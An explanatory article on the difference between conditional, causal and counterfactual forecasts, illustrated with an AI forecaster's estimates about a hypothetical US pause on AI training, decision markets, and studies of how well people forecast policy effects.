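# Conditional and counterfactual forecasts from AI as inputs to policy decisions

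## What does a conditional forecast say?

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is if some other event happens, such as the chance of a recession if a central bank raises interest rates, or of a war if a certain candidate wins. Policymakers make these judgments all the time, mostly without numbers. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce the numbers on request. An official weighing a new law can ask how likely an outcome is if the law passes and how likely it is if the law does not, and compare the two estimates.

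That difference is easy to misread, because English uses nearly the same words for several distinct questions.

### One law, four forecasts

Take a law that pauses the training of the most advanced AI systems. Let X stand for the law and Y for a major AI accident. At least four forecasts connect them:

- The plain forecast, P(Y): how likely is a major AI accident?
- The conditional forecast, P(Y|X): how likely is an accident if the law turns out to pass?
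- The causal forecast, P(Y|do(X)): how likely is an accident if a government makes the law pass?
- The counterfactual forecast: looking back, how likely would an accident have been had the law passed last year?

The plain forecast averages over everything that might happen, including the law passing or failing. It is based on the usual evidence for predictions, such as how often such accidents have occurred, how fast the technology is changing, and what precautions companies take now.

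To make a conditional forecast, a forecaster considers only the futures in which the law passes and estimates how common accidents are among them. In symbols, P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X), where X is the law passing and Y is an accident. The forecaster treats the law's passing as information about the world, so the forecast reflects whatever usually accompanies it, whether or not the law is the cause. Records of what has tended to occur together are therefore the right evidence.

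*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports a conditional forecast by Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. X is a US legislative pause before the end of 2026, and Y is more than $1 billion in damages from an event that AI primarily caused. The model estimated a 62% chance of Y if the pause passed and 8% if it did not, and a 1.5% chance that the pause would pass. The plain forecast for Y is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the pause is to pass or not, which gives 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8%, or about 8.8%.

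Opus 5's written reasoning for the 62% was that only a severe shock could get a law pausing AI training through Congress, and that such a shock goes along with large damages. The 62% therefore doesn't estimate what a pause would do, though someone reading only the 62% and the 8% might conclude that a pause causes disasters.

The causal forecast answers that question. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention, in which someone sets X and leaves everything that came before it unchanged. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl gives "What if we ban cigarettes?" as a typical case and argues that passive observation alone can never answer such questions, however large the dataset.

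Two sorts of evidence can. The cleaner one is a randomized experiment, in which a coin toss decides who gets the treatment and so nothing else can explain both the treatment and the result. The other is a set of records together with assumptions about what else was going on. Suppose that only one thing, a recent AI scare, affects both the fate of the law and the risk of an accident. Such a common influence is a confounder; call it Z. Pearl's formula is then

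P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over the values z of Z.

The formula averages how often accidents follow the law in times of scare and in quiet times, weighting each rate by how common such times are in general. The conditional forecast averages the same two rates, but weights them by how common scares and quiet times are *among the cases where the law passed*. If scares get laws passed, the two sets of weights can be very different. The formula's answer depends entirely on the assumption that Z is the only confounder, and Pearl points out that no data could confirm or refute that assumption in this simple set-up.

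*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes, in a discussion of planning software, that the conditional and causal probabilities are the same when the forecaster conditions on the full state of the world and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. That condition is hard to meet for a national law, because legislatures do not act at random and much of what influences them is unobserved.

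A causal forecast also needs a fuller description of X than people tend to supply. A pause with a year's notice is a different intervention from one that takes effect overnight. The description also needs to cover whether foreign laboratories carry on and whether American companies move staff abroad. FutureSearch's author once thought a donation had a single, well-defined causal effect, but now considers it legitimate to ask about either the direct effect or the effect including other donors' reactions.

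A video game can illustrate the difference between the second and third forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test for AI forecasters in Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilizations. A researcher could estimate a conditional probability by collecting many games and looking at those in which a civilization happened to become a republic. To estimate a causal probability, the researcher would take a saved game, switch the government to a republic by hand, and let play continue. Civilizations that become republics on their own may already be richer or more advanced, whereas editing a saved game changes only the government.

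A counterfactual forecast starts from what has already happened. Pearl writes it as P(y_x|x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was x′ and the outcome was y′. Suppose the pause was not enacted last year, and investigators traced an accident that autumn to a system whose training began in the spring. A causal forecast made last January would have averaged over all the ways the year might go. The counterfactual forecast keeps what the investigators learned and changes only the law, so if the pause would have covered that spring, the probability of an accident may be much lower.

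Experiments do not suffice here. Nobody can take patients who received a drug and run the same months again without it. Pearl's requirement is a model of the mechanism, detailed enough to work out what an individual case would have done under other circumstances. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the whole sequence as a ladder on which each step up, from association to intervention to counterfactual, demands strictly stronger assumptions or data. (Usage is loose outside this literature. Many writers call the other branch of a decision still to be made "the counterfactual", where Pearl's notation would have a do.)

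### Resolution and cancellation

A forecast is only worth scoring if everyone can agree afterwards on what happened. A question is resolved when events settle it, so a good question includes a date and criteria for resolution. "A major AI accident" is too vague to resolve. Specifying "more than $1 billion in damages by 31 December" helps, but the question's writer must also specify who counts the damages and who decides whether AI was the primary cause.

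A conditional question has two parts to resolve, a condition and an outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting website, introduced such questions in pairs in 2023, calling the condition the "parent" and the outcome the "child". In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. The site's users gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast.

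Cancelling the other question is the only fair option. The 56% forecast applied only if Bing reached its mark, so if Bing did not reach it, no event can show whether the forecast was good or bad. One of the two conditional forecasts about the pause law will also always go unscored, because a country cannot both pass a law and not pass it.

### Scores, calibration and effect sizes

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, the worst, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question. If Congress passes no pause, Opus 5's 8% forecast is the one to score. Its score is (0.08 − 0)² = 0.0064 if no accident follows and (0.08 − 1)² = 0.8464 if one does. The 62% forecast gets no score in either case.

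Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds note in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a score equal to the probability placed on the true outcome would instead reward people for always saying 0% or 100%. Someone who believes 8% can expect an average Brier score of about 0.074 by saying 8%, 0.080 by saying 0%, and 0.088 by saying 20%.

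Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the measure for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's. His paper also has an early check of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. In the 85 forecasts Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when the Weather Bureau's forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

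Calibration alone has limited value. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone choose a day for a picnic. That forecaster would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. A single result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An accident after an 8% forecast could reflect bad luck or bad judgment, and only a long run of forecasts can show which.

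Many policy questions are about how much an intervention would change an outcome, which is called its treatment effect. For the pause law, the effect would be P(Y|do(X)) minus P(Y|do(not X)), the difference between two probabilities. For an outcome such as test scores or income, it is the difference between two averages, and researchers often divide it by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual cases spread around their average. If a tutoring program raises marks by 5 points in a school system where marks have an SD of 25, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the marks follow a bell curve, that lifts a pupil from the exact middle to a little above the 57th percentile. Converting effects to SDs lets people compare a forecast about tutoring with one about, say, voter turnout, but it doesn't show whether 0.2 SD of either is worth the money.

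### What an AI forecaster is

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or with search tools and added software, that gives probabilities for future events. Typically, the user supplies a question, the resolution criteria and some background. The model then searches the web, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. Some AI forecasters are general chatbots, while others come from startups that build specialized software around a model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) names three of these startups, FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, all of which offer conditional forecasts as an explicit feature. Refunds make conditional questions a nuisance for betting markets, but a user can simply ask an AI forecaster about both branches.

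Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer a question like the one about banning cigarettes. A language model will now give a percentage for such a question. Pearl's argument applies to systems that learn only from records of which things occurred together. Language models also train on reports of experiments and many human explanations of causes, so his argument does not by itself settle whether the percentage means anything.

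FutureSearch sells separate tools for conditional and causal questions. *Decision*, its documentation for the causal tool, says to use that tool whenever the "if" is a choice the user controls, and to use a conditional forecast when the "if" is something the user only observes.

Different decision-makers need different forecasts. A plain forecast of an AI accident may persuade an insurer to raise premiums. A company that must live with whatever Congress decides can use the conditional forecast, because it wants to know what the world will be like if the pause passes, including any shocks that come with it. A legislator needs the causal forecast, because the plain one doesn't help them choose between voting yes and voting no.

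### Decisions by conditional estimate

The economist Robin Hanson proposed basing decisions on conditional estimates well before machines could supply them. His article "Decision Markets" appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 1999 and, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, explained how market estimates conditional on a decision could inform that decision. A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option. In each, people bet on the outcome that matters, and the organizer cancels the bets and returns the money if the decision-maker picks a different option. Traders therefore gain or lose money only if the decision-maker picks their market's option, so the price is an estimate of the outcome under that option.

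Hanson's *Policy Markets*, a web page posted in April 1996, already contained the core of the idea and used that year's presidential election as its example. One ticket would pay $1 if Bill Clinton won, and another would pay $1 if Clinton won *and* the United States went to war during the next term. If the first sells for 60 cents and the second for 6, traders put the chance of war given a Clinton victory at 6/60, or 10%. This calculation follows the definition of conditional probability, with prices in place of probabilities. A second pair of tickets would give the chance of war given a Clinton defeat.

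Hanson preferred such questions to the usual ones about who will win because, in decision theory, information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific choice. *My Best Idea* (2026), a look back after thirty years, adds that this pitch tended to drive away people who had come to talk about prediction markets, because they cared more about topics in the news.

Hanson's *Decision Markets* (1999), a set of slides for a talk, applies the scheme to gun control. The slides compare the price-based probability of less crime given gun control with the same probability given no gun control. A later slide, headed "Trouble: More-Informed Decider", uses the example of a company's board choosing whether to keep its chief executive to show how the comparison can go wrong when the board knows something that the traders do not.

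## Why can an accurate conditional forecast give bad advice?

Opus 5's two forecasts, a 62% chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster if the US pauses AI training and 8% if it does not, look like a strong argument against a pause. Most people would take them to mean that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely. FutureSearch's author asked for the numbers while playing the part of a senior policymaker, and judged them worse than useless for deciding whether to back the pause. The author also thought that Opus 5 had reasoned well. A pause would probably pass only after a shock, and 62% is a sensible estimate of the chance of huge damages in that kind of year. (FutureSearch concedes that it did not fix this example with its tool for causal questions.)

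### An invented model of the pause law

A small model shows how far apart the conditional and causal forecasts can be. All its numbers are made up, chosen to be close to Opus 5's.

Suppose a severe AI shock has a 2% chance of happening next year. Congress passes the pause law with probability 60% if there is a shock and 0.3% if there is not. After a shock, the risk of disaster is 80% with the law and 90% without it. In a calm year, it is 5% with the law and 7% without it. The law therefore lowers the risk in both kinds of year. In 100,000 runs of next year, the average results would be:

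| | Runs | Law passes | Disasters with the law | Law fails | Disasters without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2,000 | 1,200 | 960 | 800 | 720 |
| No shock | 98,000 | 294 | 15 | 97,706 | 6,839 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,494 | 975 | 98,506 | 7,559 |

Congress passes the law in 1,494 runs, and a disaster occurs in 975 of them, so the conditional forecast is about 65%. Without the law, a disaster occurs in 7,559 of 98,506 runs, or about 8%. The difference comes from the shocks, which occur in 80% of the runs with the law and in fewer than 1% of the runs without it.

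For the causal forecasts, Pearl's formula weights the same risks by how common shocks are overall:

P(Y|do(X)) = 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5%

P(Y|do(not X)) = 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 7% ≈ 8.7%

Passing the law would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but a legislator who read the conditional forecasts as effects would vote against it. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison points one way within every group and the other way in the pooled data.

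Better forecasting would not help. A forecaster who said 65% and 8% in many such situations would be perfectly calibrated. One who gave the number a legislator needs, 6.5% if the law passes, would score much worse. In the years when the law passed, the expected Brier score would be 0.57 for saying 6.5% and 0.23 for saying 65%.

A weaker confounder can also cause this reversal. If a shock only tripled the law's chances, from 0.3% to 0.9%, the conditional forecasts would be 9.3% with the law and 8.7% without it, so the law would still look harmful.

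### Confounders in real forecasts

In 2022 traders in a prediction market bet on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, reports an 18% chance with a no-fly zone and an implied 5.4% without one. Dynomight thinks a no-fly zone probably would raise the risk, because NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. But the market could give the same probabilities even if no-fly zones were harmless. Outsiders do not know how aggressive NATO's leaders are. Declaring a no-fly zone would reveal that they are more aggressive than people thought, and aggressive leaders might also take other steps that risk nuclear war, such as sending tanks.

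Specifying when the decision and the outcome happen removes part of the problem. Suppose traders bet on a company's share price if the board fires its chief executive. They might predict a low price only because boards fire people after the shares fall. Asking about the share price two years from now if the firing happens next month rules that out. But suppose a billionaire has just bought the company and is rumored to hate the chief executive and want to ruin the firm out of spite. A firing next month would confirm the rumor, so traders would predict a low price if the chief executive is fired, and even a terrible chief executive would look worth keeping.

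Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) uses a more recent case, a Senate race in Maine, to promote decision markets. After a new scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary jumped from 9% to 96% in a day, and the Democrats' chance of winning the seat rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point gain by the 87-point jump suggests that Platner's candidacy was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. That arithmetic assumes that the scandal affected the Democrats' chances only by pushing him out. The post proposes trading two conditional contracts directly, one for Platner leaving and one for Platner staying, and describes their prices as exactly what a decision-maker needs. Those prices would avoid the division, but they would still be conditional forecasts. Candidates tend to stay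 when no further scandal breaks, so the price of the "stays" contract would assume better luck than party leaders could count on if they decided to keep him.

Confounding can also occur in purely numerical data. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) audits AI systems that forecast numerical series. A user gives such a system two future paths for a variable X, one slightly higher than the other, and interprets the difference between the two forecasts of Y as the effect of raising X. The audit tests this method on simulated data in which a third variable, Z, affects both X and Y a step later. The simulation sets the true effect of X in advance, so the researchers can compare the system's implied effect with it. They can also remove Z's effect on X to generate the data that an experiment would have produced.

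When the confounder is known, a forecaster can consider each case separately. Opus 5 could estimate the risk of disaster with and without the law, first assuming a shock and then assuming none, and Pearl's formula would combine the estimates. The number of questions grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no confounders make 1,024 combinations for each option. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, considered this hopeless for betting markets, where the organizer would have to unwind almost all of the trades. An AI forecaster can answer two thousand questions cheaply, but its answers cannot establish that the list of confounders is complete. The list must also leave out anything that the policy affects, because holding a consequence of the law fixed would hide part of what the law does.

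### Letting the market decide

The problem comes from other influences on the decision, so an obvious solution is to remove them. The 2015 post illustrates the problem with an imaginary presidential election and seven equally likely scenarios. North Korea attacks the US in two of the seven, whoever is president. Hillary Clinton wins in three scenarios, one of which has an attack, and Jeb Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional forecast of an attack is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, although the causal forecast is 2/7 for both. The post proposed an absolute commitment to choose the president by the market's prices alone, so that the North Korean leader's fate could influence the election only through those prices.

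Dynomight argued in 2025 that this does not work, using the example of a bent coin. Suppose a trader thinks the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is then worth 40 cents to the trader. Now suppose a machine measures the coin before the flip, and the seller refunds the price unless the true chance of heads is at least 50%. If the trader thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 60%, the bet goes ahead only with the 60% coin, so the contract's value rises to 60 cents.

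Suppose a decision market trades a contract that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The organizer flips the coin only if the contract closes above 50 cents, and otherwise refunds the traders. Some traders may know more about the coin than others, so a high closing price is evidence that heads is likely. A trader who thinks the chance of heads is 40% should therefore bid more than 40 cents, because she gets her money back if the price closes low. The refund gives traders a reason to bid something other than what they believe, even though the price is supposed to pool their beliefs.

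A version with two coins shows that the order of the prices can be wrong too. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads, and everyone knows it. Coin B has the same face on both sides, and there is a 59% chance that the face is heads. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But if traders may learn which face coin B has before the market closes, its contract is a bargain. If the face is heads, the price will rise, the organizer will flip coin B, and the buyer will win. If the face is tails, the price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

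Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market website Manifold, ran this as a real market and arranged to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B up to about 90%. Another user created more markets on the two coins to try to correct the gap, but the gap remained.

Dynomight also offered a proof that no cleverer payout rule can fix this. Let x be what a trader pays, y the closing price and z the outcome, and let the payout be any function f(x, y, z), except that the trader gets x back whenever y is below some threshold c. The expected payout is then

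P(y < c) · x + P(y ≥ c) · E[f(x, y, z) | y ≥ c].

Two traders can agree about how likely the market is to reach the threshold and what will happen if it does, but disagree about what the policy would do if someone adopted it even though the price stayed low. The payout formula doesn't include that effect, so both traders expect the same payout from any bid and have no reason to bid differently. Their causal forecasts still differ, because a causal forecast averages over all cases, including those in which the market would have rejected the policy.

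The proof also matters for AI forecasters, because a score is a kind of payout. A company that trains a model on resolved conditional questions can score it only on the branch that occurred. If certain policies pass only after shocks, training will never penalize the model for inaccurate forecasts about passing them in calm times.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* listed this problem in 2002 as "decision selection bias", in which the choice itself reveals information about the world and so distorts the conditional forecast. His fullest account, the Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, uses his standard example of a board that may fire its chief executive. Each possible state of the world is a point with two coordinates, the share price if the board fires the chief executive and the share price if it does not. Traders know only that the point lies somewhere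 in an oval, while the board sees exactly where it is and picks the better option.

In this set-up, the price for "keep" is the average over only the points where keeping is better, and the price for "fire" is the average over the rest. Hanson draws an oval whose center favors firing even though the two prices favor keeping. He says he designed it as a worst case, then draws ovals with many other correlations to show that the problem is "rare overall".

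That claim has less support than it seems to, because the drawings show how often the prices mislead across a family of ovals, not how often they mislead about actual decisions. In the comments at Overcoming Bias, a reader asked how any board could know the exact point, since nobody sees both share prices. Hanson replied that the model does assume implausible knowledge and that its virtue is that it allows calculations. Another reader asked whether his claim assumes that nobody designs proposals to exploit the bias.

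*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer could win approval for a plan that loses money on average under futarchy, Hanson's name for governing by decision markets. In its example, an organization has a tradable token and adopts any proposal that traders expect to make the token worth at least 2% more. A proposer asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will join in. There is a 20% chance that it will, which would make the campaign worth $1.2 million to token holders. Otherwise the campaign is worth $100,000, so on average the holders lose $280,000. But traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if the exchange joins, and in that case the holders gain $600,000, which is 2% of the token's price in this example, so the proposal can pass. According to the post, this overstates the effect, because the proposal will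 sometimes also pass when the exchange doesn't join, and that lowers the price. The proposer still has a reason to ask before the exchange's decision is known.

Hanson's better argument is that causal and conditional forecasts differ in a decision market only if the decision uses information that the prices do not already reflect. He therefore recommends letting insiders trade, announcing the exact time of the decision, and measuring prices over a short period just before it.

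The invented pause law example supports him. Its misleading 65% comes from asking in January about a vote that might follow a shock in June. On the eve of the vote, everyone would know whether there had been a shock. Forecasters would say 5% and 7% in a calm year, or 80% and 90% after a shock, and either pair would correctly favor the law. But this advice would come too late for a legislator deciding in January whether to start drafting the bill, who would have only the misleading pair. Real votes also depend on private briefings and last-minute deals, which neither traders nor an AI forecaster would know about.

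Hanson later agreed that the coin examples produce badly biased prices. He attributed the bias to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He advised avoiding this sequence.

Dynomight had tried to block this reply with a harder version of the two-coin market. Every day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market ends at once; if it is 2, the organizer reveals what coin B is; otherwise, nothing happens. Traders can't wait for the last moment because they don't know when it will be. The market is equally likely to end before or after the reveal, so a bet on coin B goes ahead with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. It goes ahead and wins with probability 0.59. The contract is therefore worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, until the market ends.

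Hanson's solution is to add waiting as a third option. If the organizer can wait for the reveal and then choose the better coin, the chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%. With only two options, the value of that information can only show up in coin B's price. With three, traders can bet on waiting, and the price of flipping coin B *now* falls back to 59 cents. This works if the decision-maker controls the timing, as governments often do but a central bank in a banking panic does not.

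### Does the best option still come first?

Some of Dynomight's readers also objected that a decision-maker needs only a correct ranking of the options, which distorted prices may still provide. Suppose the market closes in five minutes and a trader has accidentally pushed the bent coin's price above 50 cents while still believing the probability is 40%. The trader should sell, because the high price is no evidence that somebody else has measured the coin. Whoever makes the bid that puts an option into first place will probably be held to that bid, and so has to care about what the option will really do. Likewise, anyone sure that the second-placed option is better can buy it cheaply, push it into first place and make a profit.

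This is a good argument about the last bids before a decision, if the traders know those bids are the last and have enough money to change the ranking. In Bailey's market, the ranking was correct by the close. But the argument fails in Dynomight's harder version. By the same arithmetic as before, if the trick coin's chance of heads is q, its contract is worth 2q/(1 + q), which is more than 60 cents whenever q is above about 43%. When that market ended before the reveal, the organizer could flip a coin with a 43% chance of heads even though one with a 60% chance was available.

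The Manifold article argues that such cases are artificial, because in practice nobody knows the exact odds and nobody schedules a revelation shortly before a decision. The first point is weak, because the bias requires only the prospect of learning something before the decision, and exact odds just make it easier to calculate. Finance ministries are a counterexample to the second, since they routinely make decisions after scheduled releases of economic data.

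In early 2026 another critic argued that traders' shared beliefs can be the confounder even when the market has full control. If everyone expects an expensive monument to win approval only in a boom, then approval is good news about the economy, and the monument's market price will be too high. This distortion lasts only until prices reflect the information about the economy, because approval is then no longer news. Dynomight has shown that following the market is not enough in general to prevent such distortions, and Hanson has shown that it can be enough when the timing is right. Nobody has measured how often real policy decisions meet Hanson's conditions.

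### Deciding at random

Dynomight's proof assumes that the organizer never tries an option with a low price. A decision-maker who sometimes chooses at random breaks that assumption. In 2022, Dynomight had suggested one way to do this. The decision-maker announces the roll of a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses however they like, which can include following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker tosses a coin to choose. Traders can win or lose money only when the choice was made by coin toss, so they have no reason to think about what else the choice might reveal.

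*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* extends the idea by cancelling 99.9% of the markets. (EDT is evidential decision theory, under which people choose the action that would be the best news.) Few traders would do serious research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a payout, so instead of offering $10,000 to attract them, the organizer would offer $10 million, payable only if the bets stand. The organizer could insure against that payout for slightly more than $10,000. Readers doubted that the cost would be so low. Traders may want extra compensation for such long odds, and money tied up in bets earns no interest.

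Another approach is to give every option some chance of being chosen and raise the payouts on the less likely ones. *Replication Markets* (2020) uses it to choose which published studies to repeat. Payouts on a study with probability p of selection are multiplied by 1/p, so bets on a study with a 10% chance pay ten times as much. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters then expect the same reward as they would from a separate ordinary market on each option. However, the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats as the method's main drawback.

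To limit the harm from random decisions, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have accepted, because randomly dropping a good proposal usually does less harm than randomly adopting a bad one. He says this should give good estimates for *not* adopting a proposal, but that the estimates for adopting one could still be biased.

The suggestion can correct the forecast for the pause law, but only with the right betting rule. Congress passes the law in 1,494 of the 100,000 runs, and rejecting 5% of those at random moves about 75 runs to the other branch. The forecast of disaster without the law barely changes, from 7.67% to 7.72%, and the forecast with the law stays at 65%, so the law still looks disastrous. A commenter at Overcoming Bias pointed out that bets on rejection should count only when the rejection was random. Disaster strikes in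 about 74% of those 75 runs, because most of them are shock years. Comparing that with 65% under the law correctly shows that the law helps. This comparison measures the effect in years when Congress would have passed the law anyway, when the benefit is about 8 points. The average benefit over all years is about 2 points.

None of this is available for many of the largest decisions. No country will toss a coin over a no-fly zone, and someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple cannot make Apple randomize whether to sue. Hanson has suggested using accidents instead, for example with bets on a presidential election that count only if the vote is extremely close, so that luck more or less picks the winner. But a close election is an unusual event with effects of its own. If one candidate would contest a narrow defeat, and riots followed, the bets would blame the other candidate for winning. (Randomization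 also helps in grading forecasts and in keeping forecasters honest, which are separate problems.)

### When people respond to the policy

The analysis so far assumes that the risks within each kind of year stay the same when a government intervenes. In the invented model, a calm year with the law has a 5% risk of disaster, whether the law passed by chance or because someone set out to pass it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* calls the general version of this assumption modularity. Under modularity, an action replaces the mechanism behind one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so a forecaster can learn the mechanisms separately and combine them to predict the effects of an action nobody has tried.

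In what is now known as the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic policy often violates this assumption. People act on what they expect the government to do. When the government changes its policy, they change their behavior, and the patterns in the old data no longer hold. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. For years, higher inflation had tended to go with lower unemployment, which suggested that a government could create jobs by tolerating some inflation. But once workers and companies expected the inflation, they built it into their wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

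Laboratories might respond to a pause on AI training in the same way. If they saw the law coming, they might rush to finish large training runs before it took effect and skip safety tests to do so. Suppose that raised the risk in a calm year with the law from 5% to 8%. The causal forecast with the law would then be 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 8%, or about 9.4%, which is worse than the 8.7% without it. A forecaster who identified the right confounder and applied the right formula would still get the wrong answer if they missed this response.

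A conditional forecast also depends on what people expect the government to do next. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* offers the guess that when Donald Trump announced new tariffs, share prices fell only about a tenth as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last. Traders thought a fall in the market would make him back down. If that is right, an analyst who used the fall to estimate the effect of permanent tariffs would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

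Lucas proposed modeling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and working out their behavior from that. A language model can attempt something similar in words, by reasoning about how laboratories or investors would react to a law they had never faced. Even a randomized trial may not show how a national policy would work. If a government paused training at a few randomly chosen laboratories, their staff could move to competitors that were still training. Under a national pause, they would have to go abroad or wait, and the trial would not show which they would choose.

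## How well do people forecast what a policy will do?

A randomized trial is one of the few settings that show what happens both with and without a policy, because some people get the treatment and others do not. A prediction of the difference between the two groups, made beforehand, is a causal forecast that can be scored against the trial's result. Most of the evidence on how well people forecast the effects of policies therefore comes from trials.

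### A hundred projects

The largest collection of such forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study before they have its results and ask visitors to predict them. Recent topics include cash grants to very small businesses in Iraq, office days for remote workers in Turkey, and tax exemptions for food in Papua New Guinea.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects that researchers posted on a forecasting site from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. Many of the questions were directly about the effect of one thing on another.

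On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large and which small. Vivalt advises policymakers to collect forecasts and then cut the predicted effects by about half.

Halving a forecast effect can change a decision. If a tutoring program costs $300 per pupil and forecasters expect benefits worth $500, the correction lowers the expected benefits to $250, less than the program costs. The correction also changes how large a trial needs to be. A researcher needs roughly 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD) at the usual threshold for statistical significance. That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 SD, but 1,600 for 0.1 SD. A researcher who relied on a forecast of 0.2 SD when the true effect was 0.1 SD would run a trial with only about a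 29% chance of detecting it.

In one of Vivalt's own studies, low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, about 40% of their household income at the start. Many experts were too optimistic about how much difference the money would make. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but in the second and third years they were no more satisfied than the comparison group.

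Nobody knows exactly why forecasters overestimate effects. Journals prefer striking results, so people who learn from published studies may come to expect large effects. The way researchers ask also matters a little. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) randomly varied four features of the questions about three studies, such as whether people typed a number or moved a slider. Most made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. The measured overestimate also excludes the 34 projects without results. If researchers are slower to write up disappointing findings, the true overestimate is larger.

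### Who makes the best forecasts?

In the 100 projects, academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but those who worked in a study's own field did no better than academics from other fields. This gives little support for governments' usual practice of asking an education researcher for a forecast about a school policy.

Past accuracy was a better guide to who would forecast well. People who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of superforecasters. A paid panel that forecast most of the studies was also more accurate than other users. Practice alone doesn't explain the panel's advantage, because people outside it who made many forecasts weren't more accurate.

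DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who said they were more confident were less accurate. Among each person's own forecasts, however, the more confident ones were slightly more accurate.

Individual forecasters can be more accurate when they feel surer, even if higher confidence goes with larger errors across the whole group. Suppose Ann rates her confidence at 4 or 5 out of 10, and Bob rates his at 8 or 9. Each is a little more accurate on the questions where they feel surer, but Ann is a much better forecaster than Bob. In the pooled data, the high ratings and the large errors are all Bob's. A minister can therefore learn something from which forecasts an adviser trusts most, but should not choose between advisers by how sure they sound.

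### Sizes and rankings

An earlier, much more tightly controlled experiment also found that expertise makes little difference to forecast accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 people to do a tedious online task and tried 18 ways of motivating them. Some treatments varied the pay, and others used psychological methods such as telling people how well others had done. The instructions differed by about one paragraph between treatments. Each treatment had about 550 people, enough to measure precisely how hard they worked.

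They then contacted 314 economists and psychologists, of whom 208 completed the survey. The experts first saw the results of three treatments with different rates of pay, so that they knew roughly how people responded to incentives. They then predicted the results of the other 15 treatments.

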